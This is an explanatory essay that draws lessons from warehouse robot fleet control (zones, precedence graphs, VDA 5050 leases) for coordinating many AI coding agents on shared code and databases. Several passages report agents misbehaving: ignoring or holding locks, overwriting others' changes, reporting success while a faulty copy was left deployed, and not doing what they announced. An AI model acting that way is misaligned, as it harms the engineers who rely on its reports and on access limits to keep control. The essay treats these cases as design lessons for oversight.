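# Lessons from warehouse robot fleets for coordinating general-purpose AI agents

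## How a warehouse robot fleet works and how an agent fleet resembles it

A warehouse robot fleet is a group of driverless vehicles that carry goods across a shared floor. Central software, called fleet control, assigns jobs to the vehicles, directs traffic and resolves blockages. A large site runs hundreds or thousands of vehicles in one building, so close together that one stalled machine can hold up many others. Engineers have spent decades learning to keep them from colliding, jamming or injuring anyone. Companies have begun running groups of AI agents in the same code repositories and databases, where the agents can overwrite one another's work, wait on one another and damage a live system. Warehouses are therefore an obvious place to look for methods that already work.

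### Vehicles and floors

Driverless vehicles come in two kinds. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows routes that engineers set in advance. Barrett Electronics of Illinois introduced the first AGV in the 1950s, a tow truck that followed a wire. Later AGVs steer by magnetic tape or wall reflectors. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) plans its own path between the points that fleet control gives it, so it can drive around a dropped box where a simple AGV would stop and wait.

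*Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* (Varambally, Li and Koenig, 2022) compares the three main ways warehouses arrange these vehicles. Kiva, a company Amazon bought in 2012, introduced the shelf-carrying layout, in which a low robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and takes it to a station where a person picks out the items. The person no longer walks the aisles, and that alone at least doubles a picker's output, according to a 2007 account by Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz cited in the paper. On a sorting floor, a worker puts a parcel on a robot, which carries it to the chute for its destination and drops it in. In the third layout, which has no aisles, robots run on rails across the top of a storage grid, stop above a stack of bins and dig out the one they need. The stacks at the British grocer Ocado's site in Erith are up to 21 bins deep, according to Ingenia's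 *Hives of activity*.

In all three, the robots move on a grid where each cell has four neighbours, and a central controller sends each robot its moves. Makers still sell some of these machines as autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), so the label is a less useful guide than how planning is divided between the vehicle and the central controller.

The fleets are big. Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders put its total at over one million robots. Most of them move goods. Only a few thousand are arms that can grasp an item or parcel, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* by the Chinese robotics publication 具身志 (2026), which relays an *Ars Technica* interview with an Amazon vice president. Automated Warehouse's *Kuehne+Nagel integrates Libiao sortation robots at French hub* gives the Chinese company Libiao's own figure of more than 35,000 sorting robots. Ocado Group (2026) counts more than 17,000 grid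 robots. The Norwegian grid maker AutoStore (2026) reports more than 1,950 systems in over 65 countries. A few months earlier, it had about 82,500 robots in 1,850 systems, or roughly 45 per system, according to *AutoStore Q3 2025 slides* (2025), a summary on the financial site Investing.com.

Coordination depends much more on how many robots share a floor than on how many the company owns, since robots in different buildings never meet. A single floor has from a few dozen to a few thousand robots, so twenty coding agents would be a small fleet by comparison.

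### The layers of control

Between a customer's order and a turning wheel sit four layers: job assignment, routing, traffic control and the safety system on the vehicle.

Job assignment determines which robot fetches which shelf or bin, and for which station. It never finishes, because orders keep arriving. Ocado's software updates its plan continually and can change a robot's mission mid-journey, according to Ocado Group. Failed jobs also have to be assigned again. Vulcan, an Amazon arm that picks items out of shelf compartments, got the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts between January and March 2025, 具身志 reports, but about 19.4% of requests went to a person because the system could not plan the pick. Such a handover can send the whole shelf on an extra trip, which adds traffic for robots not involved in the pick.

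*DeepFleet* (2025), an Amazon Robotics study of models that predict fleet movement, describes the problem of routing robots in the usual way. The floor is a graph of locations joined by directed edges, one for each permitted move, and there are far fewer robots than locations. Software can find the shortest path for each robot while ignoring the others, or it can plan for all of them together so that no two robots occupy the same location, or swap neighbouring locations, at the same moment. Researchers call this joint planning multi-agent path finding. Varambally and colleagues write that industry mostly plans one robot at a time because the method is simple and robust, although it leads to congestion as the floor fills up.

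A planned route is only a forecast, because real robots run late and break down, so a traffic layer decides which robots may move now. Its most common tool is the reservation, which gives one robot exclusive use of a piece of floor. Fleet control keeps a map that marks each cell of the floor as reserved (1) or free (0). A robot must reserve a cell before entering it, usually on a first-come-first-served basis, and releases it on leaving. If the robot breaks down, its cell stays reserved, so no other robot drives into it.

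The price is waiting, and *DeepFleet* includes a measure for it:

delay = (actual travel time − free-flow travel time) / actual travel time

Free-flow time is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If trips average 100 seconds and their free-flow time is 80, the robots spend 20% of their travel time delayed by one another. On shelf-carrying floors, congestion arises because parked shelves leave little room to move, while on sorting floors a sudden demand for a few chutes can cause a jam. A software team could estimate the share of time its agents lose to one another by rerunning a sample of tasks with one agent alone in the repository.

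The last layer is on the vehicle itself. Bumpers and, on many machines, laser scanners stop the drive when something is in the way, whatever fleet control has ordered. VDA 5050, a common message format between fleet control and robots of any make, leaves this job to the robot. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from IFL, the German institute that leads the format's technical development, states that the robots must themselves comply with local safety standards (the international one for driverless industrial trucks is ISO 3691-4). How often this layer has to act around people depends on whether they share the robots' workspace. Ocado's grid robots, which travel at up to 4 metres a second according to Ocado Group's *Our technology*, have the top of the grid to themselves in normal operation. Ocado's Chuck and Porter robots work beside staff, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the Proteus robot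 as moving among workers without barriers or special vests.

In this stack, the lower layers limit the harm from mistakes made in the higher ones. A poor assignment wastes a trip, and a poor route causes some delay. Even after a wrong traffic command, the robot should stop before hitting anyone, provided its scanner works. A software team that only assigns tasks to its agents has copied just the top layer, which provides the least protection.

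### Software agents and what they share

A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands or calling services. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers build around the language model: a profile that sets the agent's role, a memory, a way to break a task into steps, and the tools. The agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the results so far and chooses the next action, then ordinary software carries it out and feeds the output back to the model. The loop repeats until the task is done or the time or money budget runs out.

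Agents don't take up floor space as robots do, but they do share other resources. Two agents can edit the same file, for example. Databases are worse in one respect, because a change takes effect immediately for everyone, whereas each agent can first edit a private copy of a file. Problems with shared accounts are easier to overlook. If several agents use one login, an agent that uses up the hourly request limit locks out the others, and it may be impossible to tell from the access log which agent did it. Agents also compete for the machines that run tests and for the attention of the people who review their work. These reviewers get tired, and they are usually the scarcest resource.

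Public figures for such fleets are rare. The Chinese parcel company YTO uses more than 100 agents for route optimisation, delivery analysis and customer service, and has another 28 "digital employees" in operations and customer service, according to Xinhua's *中 택배업계 달라진다...드론·로봇·디지털 직원 등 AI 전환 '가속'* (2026). Its competitor STO also uses digital employees, which run on an agent platform named SClaw, to plan trunk routes, flag abnormal shipments and answer customers. The YTO count shows that fleets of this size exist in ordinary business, but not how much their agents interact. Ten agents that write to one table of delivery routes need much more coordination than a hundred that each answer separate customers.

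### An example fleet

A software company might have two human engineers working with twenty coding agents. All twenty-two share one repository (the store of the program's code and its history), one test database and one deployment pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and releases the program. An engineer files a request to change how the program rounds invoice totals. Agent 7 picks up the request, makes a private copy of the code, edits three files, runs the tests against the shared database and submits the change for review. After an engineer approves it, the change merges into the main code and the pipeline releases it.

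Meanwhile, nineteen other agents are doing the same with other requests. Agent 12 might rename a column in the test database while agent 7 is running its tests. The tests would fail, and agent 7 would try to fix code that was already correct.

| On the warehouse floor | In the example fleet | Why the two match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor cell | A resource, such as a file, a database table or the pipeline | It has room for few users at once, often only one |
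| Route | An agent's plan: what it will edit and run, in what order | It forecasts what the job will need, and goes out of date |
| Body | A pending change, which an agent has made but nobody has yet merged | Other work has to go around it until it is gone |
| Battery | A budget of money, computing or time for the task | It runs down with use and can run out halfway |
| Picking station | An engineer's review queue | People work at their own pace and jobs back up behind them |

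A robot's body corresponds to an agent's pending change rather than to the agent itself, because an agent that only reads can work alongside a thousand others without trouble, while its unmerged edits can get in their way. Two robots collide when they try to occupy the same place, and two software agents collide when their actions on the same resource lose a change or leave a wrong result. If agents 7 and 12 both rewrite the rounding function from the same starting copy, the second to merge either meets a conflict or overwrites the first one's work. A change that waits three days for review can obstruct other agents' edits for all three days.

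If each agent in the example fleet finishes four changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, the eighty changes need 800 minutes of review. That is 6 hours 40 minutes for each of the two engineers, which leaves them almost no time for anything else. With these figures, review would limit the fleet's output well before the number of agents did. A warehouse station can run far faster. Ocado Group gives a peak of 1,200 bins an hour, or one every three seconds. Judging whether a change to the invoicing code is right may take much more thought than taking an item from a bin.

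### Four differences that could break the comparison

The table shows which parts correspond, but a method that works on the warehouse floor may not work in the repository. One difference is that software resources have no fixed geometry. A robot can move from its cell into only four others, so fleet control can work out in advance where two robots could meet. Agent 7's work has no such layout, and its three files may depend on a fourth that nobody mentioned in the request. Two agents can also produce a wrong result without touching the same file, if one changes a function and the other writes new code that relies on the old behaviour. Reserving resources requires a list of them, which an agent may discover only as it works. Some software resources, such as the test database and the pipeline, are still as easy to name as floor cells.

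Agents can also be copied. Adding a robot takes money and floor space, which limit the size of the fleet, but adding a coding agent may take only a command and some budget. A new agent can replace a failed one in moments. Each agent can also work in its own copy of the code until its changes have to be merged, whereas robots share one floor. But no physical limit keeps agents from crowding each other, and copies of one model are liable to make the same mistake in many places. Stopping a misbehaving agent may also accomplish little if another copy is running with the same instructions and login.

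Agents are much more likely than grid robots to misread an instruction. The robots that Varambally and colleagues model accept four commands (move forward, wait, turn left, turn right), and their execution varies mostly in timing. Agents take instructions in ordinary language, which Bădică and colleagues say is prone to ambiguity that formal languages sought to prevent. They also say that telling a language model a new fact does not reliably revise what it has stored, because the fact lasts only for the current query or session. If an engineer tells an agent on Monday to leave the payments table alone, the engineer cannot rely on it to do so on Tuesday unless somebody has written the rule into its memory or, better, removed its access to the table. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes a mobile robot that responds to conversational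 prompts, so warehouses may soon have some of the same problems.

Finally, stopping an agent is not always safe. A grid robot stops when its command queue is empty, and it does no harm there apart from blocking its cell. Engineers would call this a safe state, meaning one in which a system can be left without causing further harm. Suppose instead that agent 12 is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format, one at a time, and somebody halts it after 6,000. The program that uses the records needs them all to be in the same format. While agent 12 is stopped, the program may misread either the 6,000 converted records or the remaining 4,000, and letting the agent finish may be the quickest way to return to a safe state.

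## Preventing collisions by settling the order of actions in advance

Since halting an agent halfway can do damage, it is better to keep agents out of each other's way to begin with. Joint planning does this for robots by forbidding them to share a cell or swap neighbouring ones. Li, Zanardi and colleagues (2025), in *FICO*, define these two conflicts in terms of v_i(t), the cell that robot i occupies at time step t:

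same cell: v_i(t) = v_j(t)

swap: v_i(t) = v_j(t − 1) and v_j(t) = v_i(t − 1)

A separate rule is needed to stop two robots from swapping cells, because they never share a cell at any time step. If one moves from cell 5 to cell 6 while the other moves from 6 to 5, they meet head-on between time steps, but a check of their positions before and after the move doesn't detect the collision.

These definitions treat a robot as a point, but a forklift 2.1 metres long swings through nearby cells as it turns. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) therefore also checks whether the areas two robots sweep as they move would overlap, with a margin of 15 to 30 centimetres around each machine.

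### Zone control

The simplest way to prevent these conflicts is zone control. Engineers divide the floor into sections, and the control software lets only one vehicle at a time into each. Two vehicles therefore can't collide inside a section, whatever their speed, route or delay. Someone certifying the site has one rule to check. Cao, who prefers other methods, grants that the safety logic of zone control is explicit and easy to certify.

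This method wastes floor space. One shelf-carrying robot in Cao's tests is 76 centimetres long and has a top speed of 1.3 metres a second. It needs about 8.3 seconds to clear a 10-metre section, so at most about 430 such robots an hour can pass through, and more than nine-tenths of the section's length is empty as each one crosses. Shorter sections waste less space, but each must fit the largest vehicle that might use it. Cao adds that performance depends heavily on layouts and rules that engineers draw up by hand.

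### Late robots and the precedence graph

Path-finding software can pack robots much more tightly because it plans where each one will be at every step. The plan is safe only while every robot keeps to its timetable. A planner can build in slack so that the plan stays safe if robots run up to, say, three steps late. But the slack slows every robot on every trip, and a robot that is four steps late can still cause a collision.

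A precedence graph keeps the order of the moves in a plan but drops their timing. In a paper on executing multi-robot plans safely despite delays, Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025) use a version in which each move is a node, and an arrow from one move to another means that the second may start only after the first has finished. Arrows link each robot's moves in the order of its route. Arrows also link the moves of different robots that use the same cell, so that the later robot may start moving in only after the earlier one has finished moving out.

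In a simple example, an aisle has four cells in a row. Robot A is in cell 1 and has to reach cell 4. Robot C is in cell 3 and is about to turn into a side aisle. Robot B is beside cell 2 and has to cross it. Each move takes 2 seconds. The planner schedules C to leave first, then A to pass through, then B to cross behind A.

| Move | Planned time | May start after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1: A goes from cell 1 to cell 2 | 0–2 s | (no condition) |
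| A2: A goes from cell 2 to cell 3 | 2–4 s | A1 and C1 |
| A3: A goes from cell 3 to cell 4 | 4–6 s | A2 |
| B1: B enters cell 2 from the side | 4–6 s | A2 |
| B2: B leaves cell 2 on the far side | 6–8 s | B1 |
| C1: C leaves cell 3 for the side aisle | 0–2 s | (no condition) |

Suppose C starts 10 seconds late. Under the timetable, A drives toward C after 2 seconds, and only A's scanner can prevent a crash. Under the graph, A waits in cell 2 until C reports that it has left, and B waits for A.

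The graph prevents collisions because, wherever two robots use the same cell, an arrow requires one to finish leaving before the other starts to enter. It also prevents deadlock, in which robots wait for each other forever, if it is acyclic, meaning that no trail of arrows leads back to its start. In a deadlock, a stuck robot's next move would be waiting for another stuck move, which would be waiting for another, and so on, because any move that was under way or free to start would eventually finish. Since there are only six moves, this trail would have to return to a move already on it. That can't happen in an acyclic graph, so some move can always start until all are done.

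Cao's proof that the graph is acyclic relies on the order of moves in the plan. Every arrow points from an earlier move to a later one, so no path along the arrows can return to its start. If a plan had A and C swap cells, each robot's move would have to wait for the other's, and the planner would have to reject the plan.

All this assumes that every move that starts also finishes. Zahrádka and colleagues state the guarantee for any finite delay, so it does not cover a robot that breaks down permanently in cell 3. It also does not cover a person or a fallen box, because neither is in the graph.

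Delays can also spread from one robot to another. If C is 10 seconds late, all three robots finish 10 seconds late, whereas a delay to B would hold up no other robot. Zahrádka and colleagues warn that in extreme cases one late move can delay the whole fleet. Fleet control can predict these delays, because a move can't start until every move it waits for has finished. If it detects C's delay before A sets off, it can send B across cell 2 first. B then finishes after 4 seconds instead of 18, and A finishes no later than it would have, because it had to wait for C anyway.

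### Changing the order during a run

Cao's system, SCALE, published in July 2026, makes such reversals continually. When two robots share a crossing, it bundles each robot's moves there and decides which bundle goes first. It can reverse that order only while neither bundle has begun, and it accepts no order that would create a loop. Fleet control releases each route only a few steps at a time, which leaves most of the order open to change. In simulations with random faults and interruptions, groups of 20 robots finished in 297 seconds on average, compared with 396 when the order stayed fixed. Groups of 50 averaged 648 seconds, compared with 793 under a fixed order.

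Cao reports a throughput gain of more than 30%, also from a simulation. The simulation covered three days of work by 300 robots, with a 2% chance on each task that a person would delay the robot by two minutes. SCALE mostly completed 40 to 55 tasks a minute. An existing industrial method completed 30 to 35 and needed outside intervention when it could not resolve a conflict. With another method, in which robots give way to each other locally, work had almost stopped after 42 hours.

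In the smaller, real deployment, 100 robots completed about 30,000 tasks in a working warehouse over three days, and Cao reports no collisions or deadlocks. Planning paths took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds of each ten-second round. The deployment is good evidence that SCALE works in a real building, but it doesn't show how much faster SCALE is than other methods, because Cao did not run any others there.

Li and colleagues go further and drop the long plan. Their method, FICO, plans a few steps ahead, observes what the robots actually did and plans again. In tests with random delays or newly arriving robots, it delivered 3.5 to 32 times as many items as planners that fixed whole routes in advance.

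These methods need one system that tracks every movement order. While Nissan was introducing mobile robots at its car plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, its software briefly sent two of them to the same spot at the same time, according to The News International's *Nissan's factory robots got stuck in their own traffic jam* (2026). The largest of these robots carries about 1,900 kilograms, but the outlet mentioned no damage or injury from what it called a pileup. A director at the plant said that the robots worked fine and that the hard part was connecting their software to Nissan's systems for material flow and equipment control. That connection is a plausible cause of the double dispatch, though the director did not say so. If two programs can each send out robots and neither has access to the other's orders, nothing sets which trip goes first. A software team has the same problem when its engineers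 start agents from two different tools.

### How often twenty agents would clash

Suppose the example fleet's repository has 400 files and each of the twenty agents is editing five of them at random. Twenty agents make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The chance that a given pair has no file in common is

(395 × 394 × 393 × 392 × 391) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397 × 396) ≈ 0.94

so each pair has about a 6% chance of a clash, and the fleet can expect about 12 clashing pairs. Ten agents would have about 3 and forty about 48, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet. Real edits aren't random. Some files, such as a central list of settings, attract nearly everyone, so without some division of the work, 12 is probably too low.

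### Locks

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until that agent releases it, much as zone control does with a section of floor. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tried locks in its early experiments with groups of agents on one project. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to keep two from taking the same one. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Others failed while holding it, or wrote to the file without taking it. A grid robot can't ignore a lock in this way, because it moves only when fleet control sends a command. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not help the agents.

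Locks worked better in an experiment at Anthropic in February 2026. Carlini had sixteen agents write a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). To lock a task, an agent added a small text file to the repository. If another agent had already claimed the task, Git, which stores the code and its history, forced the second agent to choose a different one. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel.

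The difference probably comes from what the locks covered. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, as if the whole warehouse were one zone. Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, and Git rejected a second claim on the same task whether or not the agents understood locking.

But task locks help only if the tasks are separate. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, and sixteen agents did no better than one because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the new compiler, so that each agent hit different bugs.

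### Private copies and merge queues

Carlini's agents and the workers in Cursor's later design each worked in a private copy of the code. This postpones collisions until the agents' changes are merged. Carlini found that merge conflicts were frequent but that the agents could handle them. At Cursor, planning agents divided the project into tasks, and workers completed them without communicating with one another. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. A Cursor engineer told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak.

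A merge queue puts finished changes in line. It adds the first to a copy of the main code, runs the tests, merges the change if they pass, and then tests the second on top of the first. This settles the order at the last moment and tests each change against the code it will join. But the queue moves only as fast as the tests. If a test run takes six minutes, the example fleet's eighty daily changes need eight hours. A fleet twice the size would have to test changes in batches or let the queue run overnight.

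Cursor ran into the same limit in a different form. One agent, the integrator, had to check and merge the work of hundreds of others, and Lin removed it because it held everyone up. Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin preferred to accept a small, steady error rate and suggested a separate clean branch for releases. Accepting some errors is reasonable for the experimental web browser Cursor's agents were building. The example fleet's pipeline releases whatever reaches the main code, so the engineers would need the clean branch before relaxing the rule.

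Cursor later tested an improved system against the old one by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes one pair of runs that used the same model. The old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and the team paused it. A single file accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts, from 1,173 different agents. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, while committing changes at about a seventieth of the old pace. It passed 80% of a test suite that the agents had never seen.

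Cursor added a neutral agent to resolve merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the conflicting change or abandon their own. When a file grows too large, the system now blocks additions until another agent has split it up. Planners must also make sure that no two parts of the project settle the same design question. Cursor introduced these changes together, along with a new version-control program, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

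### Optimistic concurrency

Optimistic concurrency lets agents work without locks but rejects a change if the resource has changed since the agent read it. Cursor tried it after locks failed. Lin found it simpler and more robust than locks, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that records every file an agent has read. If any of those files has changed by the time the agent writes, STORM rejects the write and returns the current version so the agent can try again.

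Agents read far more than they edit, so this protection adds a lot of overhead. Suppose each agent in the example fleet has read 40 of the 400 files. Another agent's five edits have about a 41% chance of touching at least one of those 40. On average, nearly eight of the other nineteen agents will change something a given agent has read, and most of those changes won't matter to that agent's task.

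In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested locks and optimistic concurrency on ten workloads with heavy overlap between agents. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another, and they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial. Optimistic concurrency was only 0.93 times as fast as working one after another and used 1.83 times as much text processing, because each rejected agent started over. With no coordination at all, only 13% of trials produced correct results. Databases have used both methods for decades, but a database transaction typically takes milliseconds, while an agent may need minutes or hours for a task. A fleet whose tasks rarely overlap would lose much less than the agents did in these trials.

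### Changes that are correct alone and wrong together

Locking the files that agents edit doesn't prevent collisions between changes to different files. Suppose agent 7 changes the invoice code to round the total once instead of rounding each line. In a different file, agent 12 writes refund code that adds up the rounded lines, as the invoice code used to do. For three items at $1.004 each, the customer pays $3.01 and gets back $3.00. Each agent's tests pass, and Git merges both changes without a conflict.

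Lyu and colleagues recorded a case of this kind on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. One agent had to find and repair three services that a faulty update had left on a bad software version, and another had to set up a small trial copy of one of them. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. The other agent then read the bad version number and built the copy from it, about two seconds before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the cluster had a faulty copy ready to take live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good version. The repair agent saw the new copy in its final check but judged it outside its task.

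Locking everything an agent reads would prevent many such cases, but agents search whole repositories, so each would soon lock most of the code and block the other agents. Lists of edited files are also a poor guide to which changes will conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines 715 sampled pairs of changes by coding agents. In 47.3% of the pairs that Git could not merge, the two agents had written to entirely different files. One likely reason is that a branch can include older changes that its agent did not make.

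Exchanging messages does not solve the problem either, at least for the models tested in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In each of the benchmark's 652 tasks, two agents exchange messages while each adds a feature to its own copy of the same program. The researchers then merge the two changes and run both sets of tests. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. Across all five models tested, the average loss was 30%. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The researchers chose features likely to interfere with each other, so ordinary work should go better.

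Messages reduced merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the conflict rate was 29.4%, against 51.5% otherwise. But messages made no significant difference to whether the merged program worked. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failures and attributed 42% of them to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist.

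Later results suggest that this loss is avoidable. *Relic* (2026) reports on 47 of these task pairs with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26, and two agents in the original set-up completed 13, still only half as many. Two agents using Relic, a system for organising groups of agents, completed 28. The lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but dividing the work no longer reduced the number of pairs completed.

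### Ordering agents' work in advance

Database designers use a precedence graph too. They draw an arrow from one transaction to another when the second reads or overwrites what the first wrote, or overwrites what the first read. If the graph has no loop, the result is the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order. The service repair and the trial copy form a loop. The repair missed the copy, so the repair would have to come first, but the copy used the unrepaired version, so the copy would also have to come first.

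A warehouse can settle the order of moves before any robot starts because it knows which floor cells each robot will cross, but an agent's task comes with no such list. Early in its project, Cursor had an agent map the dependencies between major pieces of work, and people then started agents on the pieces that could run in parallel. Lin reports that output rose but the results were not much better, partly because the agents had no way to pass on what they learned. *ATM* (2026) takes a narrower approach, requiring agents to be admitted before they write to shared files and records, but it still leaves the merging to Git.

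Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, sets only the order of the agents at the start and lets them all run at once. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has read, the later agent gets a notice, decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. If two writes land in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them. On the same ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, with correctness within 5%. Robots have no equivalent because software can't undo a collision. The method therefore suits actions that an agent can reverse, such as editing a configuration file, but not payments or emails to customers.

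In the example fleet, some dependencies are easy to specify in advance. Agent 12 can wait to rename a column in the test database until agent 7's test run has finished, and any agent whose code uses that column can wait until it has been renamed. But nobody would have thought to specify a dependency between the rounding change and the refund code. The merge queue would catch the conflict between them only if somebody had written a test that charges an invoice, refunds it and compares the two amounts.

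## Granting, limiting and withdrawing permission to act

After fleet control decides the order of moves, it must tell each robot how far it may go, and sometimes withdraw that permission, over a radio link that loses messages. The VDA 5050 message format has detailed rules for both. The German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA released version 3.0.0 in March 2026 as a voluntary recommendation, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026).

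### The base and the horizon

An order gives the robot a route as a list of nodes (points on the floor) and edges (the stretches between them). Fleet control marks each node and edge as released or unreleased. The robot may drive only on the released part, called the base. The rest, called the horizon, is fleet control's current plan for where the robot will go next, but the robot may not enter it yet. The robot must stop at the last node of the base, called the decision point, unless fleet control has released more of the route by then.

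In an example from VDA, a robot has the route f, d, g, b, h, and fleet control has released only f, d and g. While the robot drives to g, fleet control sends an update that starts at g, releases b and h, and adds i as the new horizon. If the update arrives in time, the robot drives through g without braking. Otherwise it waits at g.

Fleet control can redraw or delete the horizon in any update, but it can't change the base. Orders are sent in "best effort" mode, so the network neither confirms delivery nor resends a lost message. If fleet control tried to take back node g, it would have no way to check whether the message had arrived or whether the robot had already passed. If it then gave g to another robot, the two could collide. VDA therefore requires fleet control to assume that the robot has already driven the whole base. A lost message then only delays the robot, because it stops at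 the end of the floor still reserved for it.

Each update must begin at the node where the last base ended, so a robot that missed one update rejects the next instead of skipping part of the route. A robot that loses its connection drives to its decision point and stops.

Fleet control can also cancel an order, but VDA calls this unreliable too, for the same reason. A robot on a fixed route may continue to the next node where it can stop. Actions that the format marks as impossible to cancel run to completion, and only then does the robot report the cancellation as finished.

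A robot travelling at 1.3 metres a second with 13 metres of its path released could drive for ten seconds after losing contact. Releasing only 2.6 metres would cut that to two seconds, but the robot would have to brake whenever an update was slightly late. Cao's SCALE releases only a few steps at a time, mainly so that the order of later moves can still change.

### Release zones and leases

Version 3.0 is the first to take proper account of robots that plan their own paths, according to VDA (2026). Fleet control gives such a robot a few points to reach and a map of zones with rules, such as speed limits, one-way travel or no entry. The robot needs permission to enter a release zone, which would typically cover something like a narrow crossing.

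To get permission to enter the zone, the robot adds a request to the status message it sends to fleet control. It must do this even if its order already includes released nodes inside the zone. Fleet control can grant, reject or queue the request. Queuing confirms receipt but doesn't give permission. If no answer comes in time, the robot must stay out. When the whole robot and its load have left the zone, the robot deletes the request from its status, and fleet control can let another robot in.

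A grant can include an expiry time, which makes it a lease. Fleet control can renew the lease by sending a later expiry time, or revoke it early. Revocation works only if the message reaches the robot. If the network is down, the lease still expires on time, provided the robot's clock agrees with fleet control's.

Suppose robot A has a lease on a crossing until 10:05. At 10:01, fleet control revokes the lease to let robot B through, but the message gets lost. If fleet control admitted B straight away, A could still drive in at 10:02. VDA prevents this by requiring fleet control to treat a revoked permission as still in force until the robot confirms that it has given it up, so B has to wait. Even when the lease expires at 10:05, A may no longer enter, but it may have gone in at 10:04 and still be there.

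For a robot that is inside when its permission ends, the zone's definition sets one of three behaviours in advance:

- **Stop:** the robot halts where it is and reports a critical error. This is the default.
- **Continue:** the robot carries on along its path.
- **Evacuate:** the robot runs its own routine for leaving the zone.

Stopping would be a poor choice in a narrow crossing, where one halted robot blocks the others, and a better one where further movement could do damage. A robot that continues or evacuates keeps its grant on record until it leaves the zone. A robot that stops can confirm the revocation while it is still in the zone, so fleet control needs to know the robot's position as well as its permissions. The same applies when a person takes manual control of a robot, because the robot then deletes all its zone requests, even if it is standing in a release zone. VDA suggests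 that fleet control keep tracking the robot's position before clearing others to enter.

### How much to decide centrally

Release zones are a compromise between central and local control. Each robot chooses its own path, and fleet control decides only which robots may enter the places where they could conflict. VDA 5050 also has a stricter kind of zone, in which the robot proposes one or more paths and may drive only on a path that fleet control has approved. Fully local control looks risky on a crowded floor, since it nearly halted work in Cao's simulation.

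There is less evidence on software agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that developers should specify coordination separately from the agents. The specification would include who may send messages to whom, who has the final say on each kind of decision, and what happens when an agent fails to answer. VDA 5050 specifies some of this for robots.

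Researchers tested five arrangements of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In one arrangement, three agents worked independently and software combined their forecasts. In another, a planning agent divided each question among specialists and combined their answers. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The independent agents scored 0.159 and cost $0.10 per question, while the planner and its specialists scored 0.162 and cost $0.31.

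Across all five arrangements, scores ranged from 0.153 to 0.181, and none of the ten pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test therefore provides no evidence that a central planner improves forecasts, and using one cost three times as much. Because forecasting agents share nothing they could damage, the result is a reason not to add a central planner to independent work, but it has little bearing on who should control a shared database.

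### Leases for software agents

In the example fleet, the engineers could treat the test database as a release zone. Agent 7 requests access from a lease service, a small program that records which agent holds which resource, and receives a database password that expires after ten minutes. While agent 7 works, the software that runs it renews the lease every five minutes. If agent 7 crashes at a random moment, the database becomes free five to ten minutes later, with an average of 7.5 minutes. Cursor's early locks had no time limit. A shorter lease would free the database sooner, but a brief fault in the lease service would then interrupt more work.

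An agent stuck in a loop is still running, so under automatic renewal its lease never ends. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, addresses a similar problem with time limits on requests. A progress report may restart the clock, but there should always be a maximum. A lease could also have a maximum, for example an hour, after which a person or a separate program has to check that the agent is making progress.

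The engineers can also release an agent's work a few steps at a time. For example, Agent 12's plan for converting the 10,000 customer records could be to back them up, convert them, compare a sample with the backup and then delete the backup. An engineer could release the first three steps and put the decision point before the deletion, which nobody can undo. The password for those three steps should not let the agent delete the backup, because an agent doesn't always do what it announced, and a decision point that exists only in its instructions may not stop it.

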